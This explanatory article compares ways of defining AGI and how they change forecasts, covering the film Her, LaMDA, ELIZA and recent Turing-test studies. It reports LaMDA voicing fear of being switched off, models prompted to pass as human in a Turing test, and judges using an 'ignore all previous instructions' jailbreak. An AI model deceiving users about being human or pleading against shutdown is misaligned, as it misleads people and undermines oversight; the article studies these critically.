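# Defining AGI by human-like conversation or by capability, and what the choice does to forecasts

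## What counts as a definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers, companies and forecasters have disagreed for more than two decades about what "broad" and "human-level" should mean. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) states that no agreed definition exists. Melanie Mitchell, who studies machine cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, said on Science Friday (*‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?*, 2025) that people have defined the term in so many ways that it has almost lost any rigorous meaning.

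Confusion over the definition matters because people predict when AGI will arrive and plan around those dates. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article, Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential. The article is about OpenAI's suggestion that its model GPT-6 Astra may have achieved AGI or come close.

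### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an unstable arms race, and he needed a name for AI that could replace people throughout a war economy. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now requires a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud was working outside the AI field and prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology.

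AI researchers took up the phrase in the early 2000s. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, credits Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind) with coining it in 2002, five years after Gubrud's paper. Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a name for a small research community. According to Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, many in that community wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. They thought their field had shrunk to single tasks after successes such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone working on narrower problems.

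Goertzel's definition of AGI requires more than Gubrud's. It calls for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was built. A machine with no self-understanding could meet Gubrud's definition if it could run a factory.

### Five kinds of definition

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in current use and calls AGI a "family of related concepts". Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it. For comparing forecasts, it is enough to sort definitions into five broader kinds, according to what would have to happen before someone could say AGI had arrived.

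Under a *behavioural* definition, a system is AGI if it acts like a human in some way that an observer can check. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a human and must say which is which. Other versions involve no deception. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Such definitions are easy to understand and fairly easy to test, but a machine may be able to do the chosen act without the general ability that humans rely on to do it. Mitchell pointed out on Science Friday that people once thought superhuman chess would need superhuman general intelligence, but Deep Blue achieved it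 without. She thinks the same has now happened with fluent conversation.

An *experience-based* definition depends on what a person thinks and feels when using the system. People seldom write one down, and the closest they come is slogans, such as "Feel the AGI", which circulates in San Francisco. *agi (disambiguation)* quotes a friend of the essayist saying, "We'll know AGI when we see it," and concludes that for believers the specific milestones matter less than "a feeling of existential weight". Someone who takes Samantha, the artificial companion in the film *Her*, as the standard because she makes a person feel understood is using a definition of this kind. Under such a definition, two people can use the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies without either being wrong about the system itself.

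*Capability-based* definitions set a level of performance and a range of tasks, regardless of how human the system seems. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and others proposed that an AGI would, in Sarma and colleagues' wording, "match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which Hendrycks's group measures with a profile of separate abilities. Google DeepMind's version, as Fletcher and Khan quote it, is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This definition is hard to apply because both "humans" and "most" are ambiguous. Fletcher and Khan observe that "humans" might mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average over everybody, which are very different standards.

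Researchers who prefer capability-based definitions also disagree about which capability counts. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, with no reference to humans. François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests for AI, wants to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. He objects to scoring the skills a system already has because a developer can produce them with enough training data, so a high score is little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar task. By his measure, a system could do many tasks well and still not count as AGI.

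The range of tasks has also narrowed over time. Minsky's definition required a machine that could grease a car, but many of the systems that people now discuss as candidates for AGI would not have to do physical work. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

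An *economic* definition judges a system by its performance on paid work. The most widely cited one, in OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes systems that need a person to steer them and systems that only match human workers. Work nobody pays for doesn't count, but manual work does, since the charter makes no exception for it.

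Paraphrases of the charter tend to omit these conditions. Sarma and colleagues attribute to it a standard of work "at or above human level", which a system could meet by only matching humans. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's public definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. That version leaves out plumbing, nursing and construction, so a forecaster using it could reasonably predict an earlier date than one using the charter.

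The charter also leaves open whether "most" is measured by tasks, jobs, hours or wages. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, weights jobs by money, as Fletcher and Khan report. In his "Economic Turing Test", an AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann's threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money, but he calls the result "transformative AI" and avoids the term AGI. Other writers use "transformative AI" for an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which could come long after the machines capable of causing it.

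The fifth kind is *definition by declaration*, under which AGI exists once a named person, company or panel says so. One of the largest commercial agreements in the industry used this kind of definition. Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide that it had, according to Fortune. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI then announced new terms, under which OpenAI would still make the declaration and an independent expert panel would verify it.

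Such a panel still needs a criterion for verifying the declaration. Simon Willison's weblog history of the clause quotes a press report saying that investor documents from OpenAI tied AGI to the ability to generate the profits owed to backers including Microsoft, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a very profitable chatbot would count as AGI even though a highly capable system that its owner gave away would not. The arrangement ended in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now holds a non-exclusive licence until 2032 however far the technology advances. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains to declare AGI and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it. A company can still declare that it has built AGI, but the declaration would have no effect under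 this contract.

### From a definition to a date

None of the wordings above is ready for a forecaster to use. A forecast needs an *operationalisation*, a concrete test or measure that stands in for a vague concept. The coffee test is an operationalisation of general competence in the everyday physical world. It has a common weakness, which is that a machine can pass without having the general competence the test is meant to measure. A robot built only for kitchens might pass but be useless in a garage.

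Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which combine predictions from many people, publish each question with *resolution criteria*, the written conditions for settling it. These might specify a test, a passing score, and the evidence that counts. The criteria prevent later disputes over wording, but Sarma and colleagues note that they also narrow the definition of AGI. Because a narrow definition is easier to meet than a broad one, the researchers expect these platforms to produce earlier dates than surveys that define AGI more broadly. Their reasoning rests on how the questions are written, and no AGI question with a distant date has yet been settled to confirm it.

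Forecasters usually report a *median date*, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070. Her median date is 2040, but she does not especially expect AGI in that year, and she takes 2030 seriously enough to plan for it. A group's median date is commonly that of its middle forecaster, with half the members giving earlier dates and half giving later ones.

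Suppose two forecasters agree about everything that will happen. Both expect that a machine will pass as human in hours of conversation with a suspicious judge in 2030, that machines will do most office work as well as the people now employed to do it in 2034, and that machines will outperform humans at most paid work, including manual work, by 2040. The first defines AGI by the conversation and forecasts it for 2030. The second uses the definition in OpenAI's charter and forecasts it for 2040. A newspaper would report a ten-year disagreement between experts, but the dates differ only because the two define AGI differently.

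Real forecasts can differ in much the same way. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will first exist, probably inside the company that developed it, while the economist is predicting its effects after wide deployment. Electricity took decades to raise productivity in factories, although software spreads much faster than wiring.

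Some disputes about dates remain even when forecasters share a definition. A third forecaster might use the charter's definition and expect AGI in 2075, in which case the disagreement is about machines or how fast people will improve them. Sarma and colleagues find plenty of this kind of disagreement among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data. A practical test is to ask each forecaster about the intermediate events without using the word AGI, because any disagreement that remains is about the world rather than the definition.

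### Ability, human likeness and inner experience

Discussions of AGI often confuse three questions: what a system can do, how human it seems, and whether it has any inner experience. Capability-based and economic definitions concern the first. Behavioural definitions often concern the second, and so do experience-based ones, since people are more likely to feel understood by something that seems like a person. The experience in an experience-based definition is the user's, not the system's, so a machine with no inner experience could provide it.

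The systems Gubrud described in 1997 might or might not follow the design of the human brain, and they did not have to be "conscious" or have any other competence that their application did not strictly require. Later users of the term have been less careful. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, a machine far above the human level, or else are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. He also separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but, in his view, general.

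The three questions are logically independent, but researchers dispute whether they are independent in practice. Agüera y Arcas argues that mastering language would enable a machine that talks like a person to do an open-ended range of other tasks. Mitchell, in her remark about conversation, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same chatbots. She also counts self-awareness as a key part of intelligence, because a system that can reason about its own thinking can better tell when it is wrong. That claim is about ability, and tests of whether a system recognises its own errors could provide evidence about it. Whether the system feels anything is a separate question, and someone who thinks AGI requires feeling could accept every test result and economic statistic and still say that AGI has not arrived.

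## The companion in the film Her as a standard for AGI

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is set in near-future Los Angeles. Theodore, a lonely man whose marriage is ending, buys an operating system that adapts to its user. He asks for a female voice, the system names itself Samantha, and the two become a couple. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of Wired, wrote in the Taipei Times in April 2025 that the term AGI probably makes readers think of Samantha or of the hostile Skynet in *The Terminator*.

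Samantha, the companion in *Her*, is a popular picture of AGI rather than a formal test, and people who use her as a standard can mean very different things. In *If Her Era Has Arrived, What Is Next?*, a student essay from the business school ESSEC, Huang treats Samantha as an AGI companion and argues that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, falls short of human intelligence because it lacks consciousness, a body and true understanding. But Samantha has no body either, and viewers can disagree about whether she is conscious, so anyone using her as a benchmark first needs to write down what she does.

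### What Samantha does

By the end of the film, Samantha is talking to thousands of people at once and says she loves hundreds of them. She then leaves with the other operating systems for a place she cannot explain to Theodore. In his review, *Our personal AI companions of the future*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil objected to how fast she improves. He expects a human-level AI to double in capability roughly every year, and Samantha improves much faster than that in a story that seems to last a year or less. The Samantha of the early scenes, whom Kurzweil describes as Theodore's administrative assistant and therapist, is a fair standard for human-level ability.

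| What Samantha does | How an observer could test it |
|---|---|
| Talks fluently, by voice, about anything | Judges choose the subjects over many hours and count factual errors, awkward delays and lost threads |
| Remembers one person | After six months, ask about details from early conversations, including some that have since changed |
| Takes the initiative | Count the useful things the system does unasked, and subtract the unwelcome ones |
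| Handles Theodore's affairs | Give the system a real inbox and calendar for a month and count the errands it completes correctly |
| Jokes | Compare how often people laugh when talking to the system and to another person |
| Notices moods | Compare the system's guess about a speaker's mood with what the speaker reported privately |
| Grows | Teach the system an unfamiliar subject and test it again months later, with no new version from the developer |

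Existing systems come closest on speech. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode for GPT-4o that people could interrupt mid-sentence. The Japan Times (2024) thought its most impressive skill was discussing what it "saw" through a phone's camera in real time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed "human-level response times and expressiveness" for the new mode in his blog post *GPT-4o*. Paying users first received the model without the new voice features, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*.

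A response to mood is harder to assess, because an observer would also have to know what mood the user was in. In Marketplace's *Creating “humanlike minds” is the next step in AI development* (2023), John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, said he was struck by how Samantha hears that Theodore is low and changes her voice slightly to sound sympathetic. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI claimed that its new model had greater "EQ", or emotional intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reported that the model seemed to have mastered "reading the room", such as recognizing when a user would rather have a conversation than a pile of facts.

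*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures memory more directly. It places the answers to 500 questions inside long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Some questions ask for a single fact. Others require the assistant to combine several conversations, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, or recognise that the user never mentioned the matter. Commercial assistants and models built to read long texts lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to recall information across sustained interactions. Those systems date from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to newer ones, but Theodore would soon notice mistakes of this kind. Hendrycks's group also includes memory among the abilities it uses to define AGI.

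In 2025, Lichfield described AI agents that could handle practical tasks such as making a purchase or filling in a web form. He called their performance mixed and expected it to improve dramatically. A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said new releases had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, according to R&D World. Brockman was describing his own company's product, and he added that the technology remained "very jagged" and still couldn't do some basic tasks.

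Samantha shows initiative, which is separate from competence. She compiles Theodore's best letters into a book and finds a publisher before telling him. She also brings in a human surrogate so that she and Theodore can have sex, which upsets everyone involved. Lichfield complained that agents, by contrast, would pursue only the goals a user had set.

Growth may be the biggest gap between current chat products and the companion in *Her*. These products commonly store notes about a user or search old conversations, but the underlying model stays the same until the developer replaces it. Such a companion can have more information about Theodore in June than in January without having become better at anything.

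### Performance, feeling understood, and feeling

"A machine like Samantha" could mean a machine that performs as well as she does, one whose user feels understood, or one that has feelings. An observer can score the performance with tests like those in the table. A survey can measure whether users feel understood, but there is no agreed test for whether the machine has feelings.

Kurzweil notes that Theodore's friend Amy, who has grown close to an operating system herself, accepts his relationship with Samantha as real, while his wife Catherine does not. Catherine could grant everything about Samantha's memory and wit and still not change her mind.

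Licato doubts that anyone could settle whether such a system has feelings. He asks his students how they know that he feels emotions, and the answer is that they infer it from small signals in his behaviour. If a machine produced the same signals, he argues, it would be very hard and perhaps impossible to tell whether it felt anything, and people would have to ask whether the distinction mattered. But his students also know that he has a brain and body like theirs, whereas a language model has learned from human writing how people express emotion and would produce the signals whether or not it felt anything.

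### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued that the conversational language model LaMDA had feelings. LaMDA had learned from "a giant archive of web pages" (*Do large language models understand us?*). In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) gave his colleagues the transcript of an interview from that March, in which LaMDA's replies describe joy, loneliness and a deep fear of being turned off. According to Fortune (2022), he told the Washington Post that if he had not known what LaMDA was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or nine who "happens to know physics".

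The transcript is weak evidence for feelings. Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient and asks whether that is true, which invites a yes. He marks several of his own prompts as edited. When he asks what brings it joy, the reply includes time with friends and family. Lemoine also points out that LaMDA has described being in a classroom, which never happened, and LaMDA replies that it was trying to empathise. A model that generates descriptions of events that never happened could also generate false descriptions of feelings.

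Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two leaders who rejected Lemoine's claim, had just written in The Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. His views were consistent, because a system can be intelligent without being sentient.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied both, writing in *Nonsense on Stilts* that LaMDA and similar models only match patterns and that their sentences mean nothing. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh also thought Lemoine's claim was nonsense, but his reason was that nobody knows what sentience is, so nobody can know whether LaMDA has it. Inframethodology's *Sentience on Stilts* finds this reasoning strange and gives the example of the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions.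 People can deny that the toy is conscious without a theory of consciousness, because they can see how it works. LaMDA is a harder case. During the interview, Lemoine told it that some of its many billions of weights might correspond to feelings, and that engineers did not know how to find them.

### The case for companionship as a test

Even someone who sets feelings aside might think that a machine able to do Samantha's job must be generally intelligent. The argument runs as follows:

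1. Open-ended companionship can touch any subject.
2. Keeping it up for months takes memory, learning and social understanding.
3. A system with those abilities, on any subject, has general intelligence.

Licato explains that researchers call a problem "AI complete" if any algorithm that solved it would have what it takes to do everything else a typical human can. Mitchell recalled that chess was once a candidate, and Licato adds the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Machines mastered both without becoming AGI. Companionship looks like a better candidate because it has no fixed rules or board, but a companion succeeds when its user is content, which is a less objective test than winning at chess.

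### Any subject at all

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, accepted typed sentences on any subject without understanding them. It searched each sentence for a keyword and applied a matching rule. One rule replaced "I am" with "How long have you been" and repeated the words that came after it. If no rule applied, ELIZA printed a stock phrase such as "please go on", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

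Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, who can reasonably answer a remark about a boyfriend or a father by asking to hear more. The program therefore needed no information about boyfriends or fathers. Weizenbaum had specific reasons for not considering ELIZA intelligent, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024).

Even the published conversation makes the program look a little better than it was. Berry and Ciston (2024) compared it with a version from March 1965 in the MIT archives and found different wording and hand edits. They think Weizenbaum probably assembled the text from several conversations.

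Companionship tests the breadth of a machine's abilities only if the user, or a judge acting as the user, looks for gaps. A defender of the standard can reply that Samantha has to supply the things Theodore asks for. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes a similar point from Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. But Turing imagined an interrogator who was trying to catch the machine out. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may talk about the same few things every evening and never find out that the machine knows no chemistry.

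### Months of company

ELIZA also showed how easily people can become attached to a program. Weizenbaum reported in 1967 that his secretary, who knew she was talking to a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He concluded in 1976 that very short exposures to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Weizenbaum is the only source for the secretary's story, and Berry and Ciston at one point wondered whether she was a composite, though they later became fairly sure of her name. IEEE Spectrum reports that many users formed emotional attachments, which persisted even after Weizenbaum explained that the program did not understand them.

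Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that computers produce. Because of this effect, a user's sense of being understood is poor evidence of what a machine can do.

The premise about months of company still partly holds, since the encounters with ELIZA were short. Jonze got the idea for *Her* from a chatbot he tried in the early 2000s, which he recalls was exciting for about 20 seconds before the conversation broke down. Keeping someone's interest for half a year should be much harder.

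Companion apps such as Replika, which offer a character to talk to rather than a tool for work, are a partial test of this. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025), talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, week-long experiment, the companion reduced loneliness consistently. How well the chatbot performed helped explain the benefit, but whether it made people feel heard explained more.

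A week is still much shorter than six months. Loneliness can also fall even if the software has learned nothing, because the user does much to sustain the relationship by supplying topics and overlooking mistakes.

How people feel about a reply also depends on who they believe wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic responses written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the responses. Participants rated responses labeled as human more empathic and supportive, but gave them lower ratings when they suspected that AI had helped. A survey of whether people feel understood by an AI therefore measures their beliefs about who wrote the replies as well as the AI's skill.

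A warm voice also makes a system seem more like Samantha, without improving its memory or judgement. In May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her" during OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o, in which the model complimented a young man on his hoodie in what The Japan Times called a coy woman's voice. Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha, then said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system. Gerut (2024) reported in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* that she found one of ChatGPT's voices "eerily similar" to her own and that OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress.

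In 2023, Altman praised *Her* for "the whole interaction models of how people use AI" (quoted in Global Nerdy, 2024). In his blog post, he likewise called GPT-4o's voice mode the best computer interface he had ever used, but he did not say that GPT-4o was AGI. He wrote that OpenAI had yet to add personalisation, access to the user's information and the ability to act on the user's behalf, all of which Samantha has from the start.

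### From good company to general ability

If being good company showed general ability, the most companionable model should also do well on other tests. GPT-4.5 fits that expectation poorly. When OpenAI released it in February 2025, Altman wrote that it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. He also warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" and called it "a different kind of intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that it already lagged competitors in capability. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said that o1, an earlier OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was better on most problems. Yet people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in a five-minute Turing test.

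Pleasant conversation does, however, go with some kinds of competence, though it is a poor guide to the rest. OpenAI attributed the model's usefulness to broader knowledge and a better grasp of what users want, as well as to "EQ", and the first two are real abilities. Aaron Levie, whose company Box had tested the model, told Axios that it was about 20% better at tasks such as extracting the right information from very large datasets.

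LaMDA raises the same difficulty about range. In Lemoine's interview, it discussed the themes of *Les Misérables*, interpreted a Zen koan and composed a fable about a wise owl. This is broader than anything ELIZA could do, but no one in the interview asked LaMDA to learn a new skill or complete a piece of work. A Google spokesperson, quoted by 9to5Google, said it made no sense to approach the long-term possibility of sentient or general AI by anthropomorphising today's conversational models.

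Marcus raises this objection to every claim that AGI is near. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, he called large language models "deeply flawed imitators that are preying on the Eliza effect". He is right that an impression of intelligence proves little. But the ELIZA effect concerns how observers judge a machine, so it cannot explain away a correct proof or a program that runs. Marcus supports his claim that the models are deeply flawed with separate evidence, such as models that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three. Anyone can repeat these tests on newer models, which may pass them.

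The standard can also go wrong in the other direction, by excluding a system that should count as AGI. A system that proves hard theorems but cannot hold a conversation would fail as a companion. It would be right to exclude it if it could do only mathematics, since it would then be as narrow as Deep Blue. Marcus's favourite AI, AlphaFold 3, is a real example of such a narrow system. It predicts the structures of biological molecules but cannot write or judge a sonnet.

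Suppose the silent system can also design drugs, run a factory and do a company's accounts, all from written specifications. Gubrud would probably have called it AGI in 1997. The Samantha standard would still exclude it, so failing as a companion does not show that a machine lacks general ability.

One reply is that no such system could exist, because much of that work is dealing with people. Lichfield similarly includes acting on hunches, reading the room and handling other people's irrationality in his list of what people do in a normal working day. *agi (disambiguation)* asks whether falling in love counts as a cognitive task alongside doing taxes and negotiating a salary. If it does, a machine that matched people at every cognitive task would have to be capable of something like Samantha's side of the romance, and the companion standard would become part of a capability-based definition.

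### Dates for three kinds of Samantha

If AGI arrives when users feel understood, it has arguably arrived already. Altman's own account would date it to February 2025, and a generous reading of Weizenbaum's anecdote would date it to the 1960s. The date depends on how many people must feel this way, for how long, and compared with what. A forecaster could ask when most people who have used a companion for six months will say it understands them as well as a close friend does. That standard is much harder to meet, and Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the companion is a machine would lower its ratings.

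If AGI requires Samantha's performance, it has not yet arrived. Nobody appears to have tested a single system on the whole table over months, and Brockman's account of jagged ability suggests that a 2026 system would do very well on some rows and badly on others. Licato said in July 2023 that technology like Samantha was probably less than five years away, so by the summer of 2028, provided that regulation and hardware did not hold research back. Kurzweil gave a similar date, 2029, which Souppouris (2014) reported that February in *Celebrated futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks Her will be a reality by 2029*. His forecast was for the human-level Samantha, without her later growth.

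If AGI requires the machine to feel something, no one could check a forecast of when it will arrive. Forecasters could instead predict when most people will believe that their companion has feelings, which a poll could measure. Licato expects many users to stop caring about the difference between real and simulated feelings once they can no longer detect it.

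## Turing tests of five minutes and of two hours

The judge in a Turing test is trying to expose the machine, unlike the user of an AI companion, so passing should be better evidence of ability. How much better depends on who judges and for how long. Language models have already passed a five-minute test with ordinary people as judges, but forecasters in late 2025 expected the first pass of a two-hour test with expert judges around 2029.

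### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man played.

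In the version most researchers now treat as standard, the machine competes against a person and the judge must say which is which. Because the players only exchange text, Turing thought the game drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. In one of his sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the player waits about 30 seconds before answering 105,621. The player is as slow as a person and also makes the kind of mistake a person makes, since the correct sum is 105,721.

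Turing treated playing the game well as sufficient, but not necessary, for a positive answer to his question. He granted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it lost the game. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that if a machine could play well anyway, the objection would not matter. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

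Some people have since used that forecast as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the University of Reading announced on this basis that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) calls this a misreading, because Turing's own benchmark was how often the interrogator errs when a man imitates a woman. The paper also points out that in 1952 he expected a machine to need at least 100 years to pass. That is at least twice as long as he had allowed for the 70% figure, which suggests he had a harder standard in mind.

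### Five minutes with ordinary judges

The best evidence that a machine can pass a Turing test is in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. The researchers randomised the experiment and pre-registered it, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

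Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human "witness". The judge exchanged messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to decide which was human. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s keyword program. In a short prompt, the researchers told all three language models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the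 human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time, so the researchers counted a machine as passing if judges did no better. This is close to Turing's own benchmark, which was how often judges are right when a man imitates a woman. When Temtsin and colleagues ran that game, judges identified the man in 43% of games, which was not significantly different from chance.

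A result of 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying. But the same judges identified ELIZA as the machine most of the time, and in both groups they took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human significantly more than 50% of the time. Inattentive judges would not produce either result.

The gap between 73% for GPT-4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o is partly due to different prompts, since GPT-4o was never given the persona in this test. In an earlier and easier version, in which judges spoke to one witness at a time, people took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time. Jones and Bergen defend using a persona because every AI system needs some instructions, and a language model with none would fail for the trivial reason that it would say it was an AI. But even the short prompt without a persona told the models what they had to do. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More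 Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out how to do so.

The judges mostly made conversation. In 61% of games they used small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) or the way the conversation flowed (23%), though some could only say that an answer felt right.

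Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges who thought a witness was human because it didn't know something were also right unusually often.

It is odd that GPT-4.5 won 73% of games, because judges who consistently prefer the machine are responding to a real difference between it and people. A judge who knew this could reverse every verdict and be right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so some would beat others just as regularly. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. The result establishes that judges could not pick out the person in a short chat.

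That also fulfils Turing's forecast for average interrogators, about 25 years late. A commenter in *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the preprint, objected that ELIZA would have passed by the same definition in 1966. ELIZA would have come close, since judges in 2025 identified it correctly 77% of the time, a little above Turing's 70% limit.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

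Ray Kurzweil's 2029 date for a human-level Samantha matches the deadline of a bet he made in 2002, twelve years before he reviewed *Her*. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. According to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the loser's $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

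*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets rules for a far longer test than the one in San Diego. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 in all. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories. A session consists of at least three such trials.

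To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. The judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The ranking prevents a computer from passing merely because the judges call everyone human. It also adds some luck, because if the judges could not tell the computer from the foils, the ranks would be random and the computer would sometimes rank low enough to fail.

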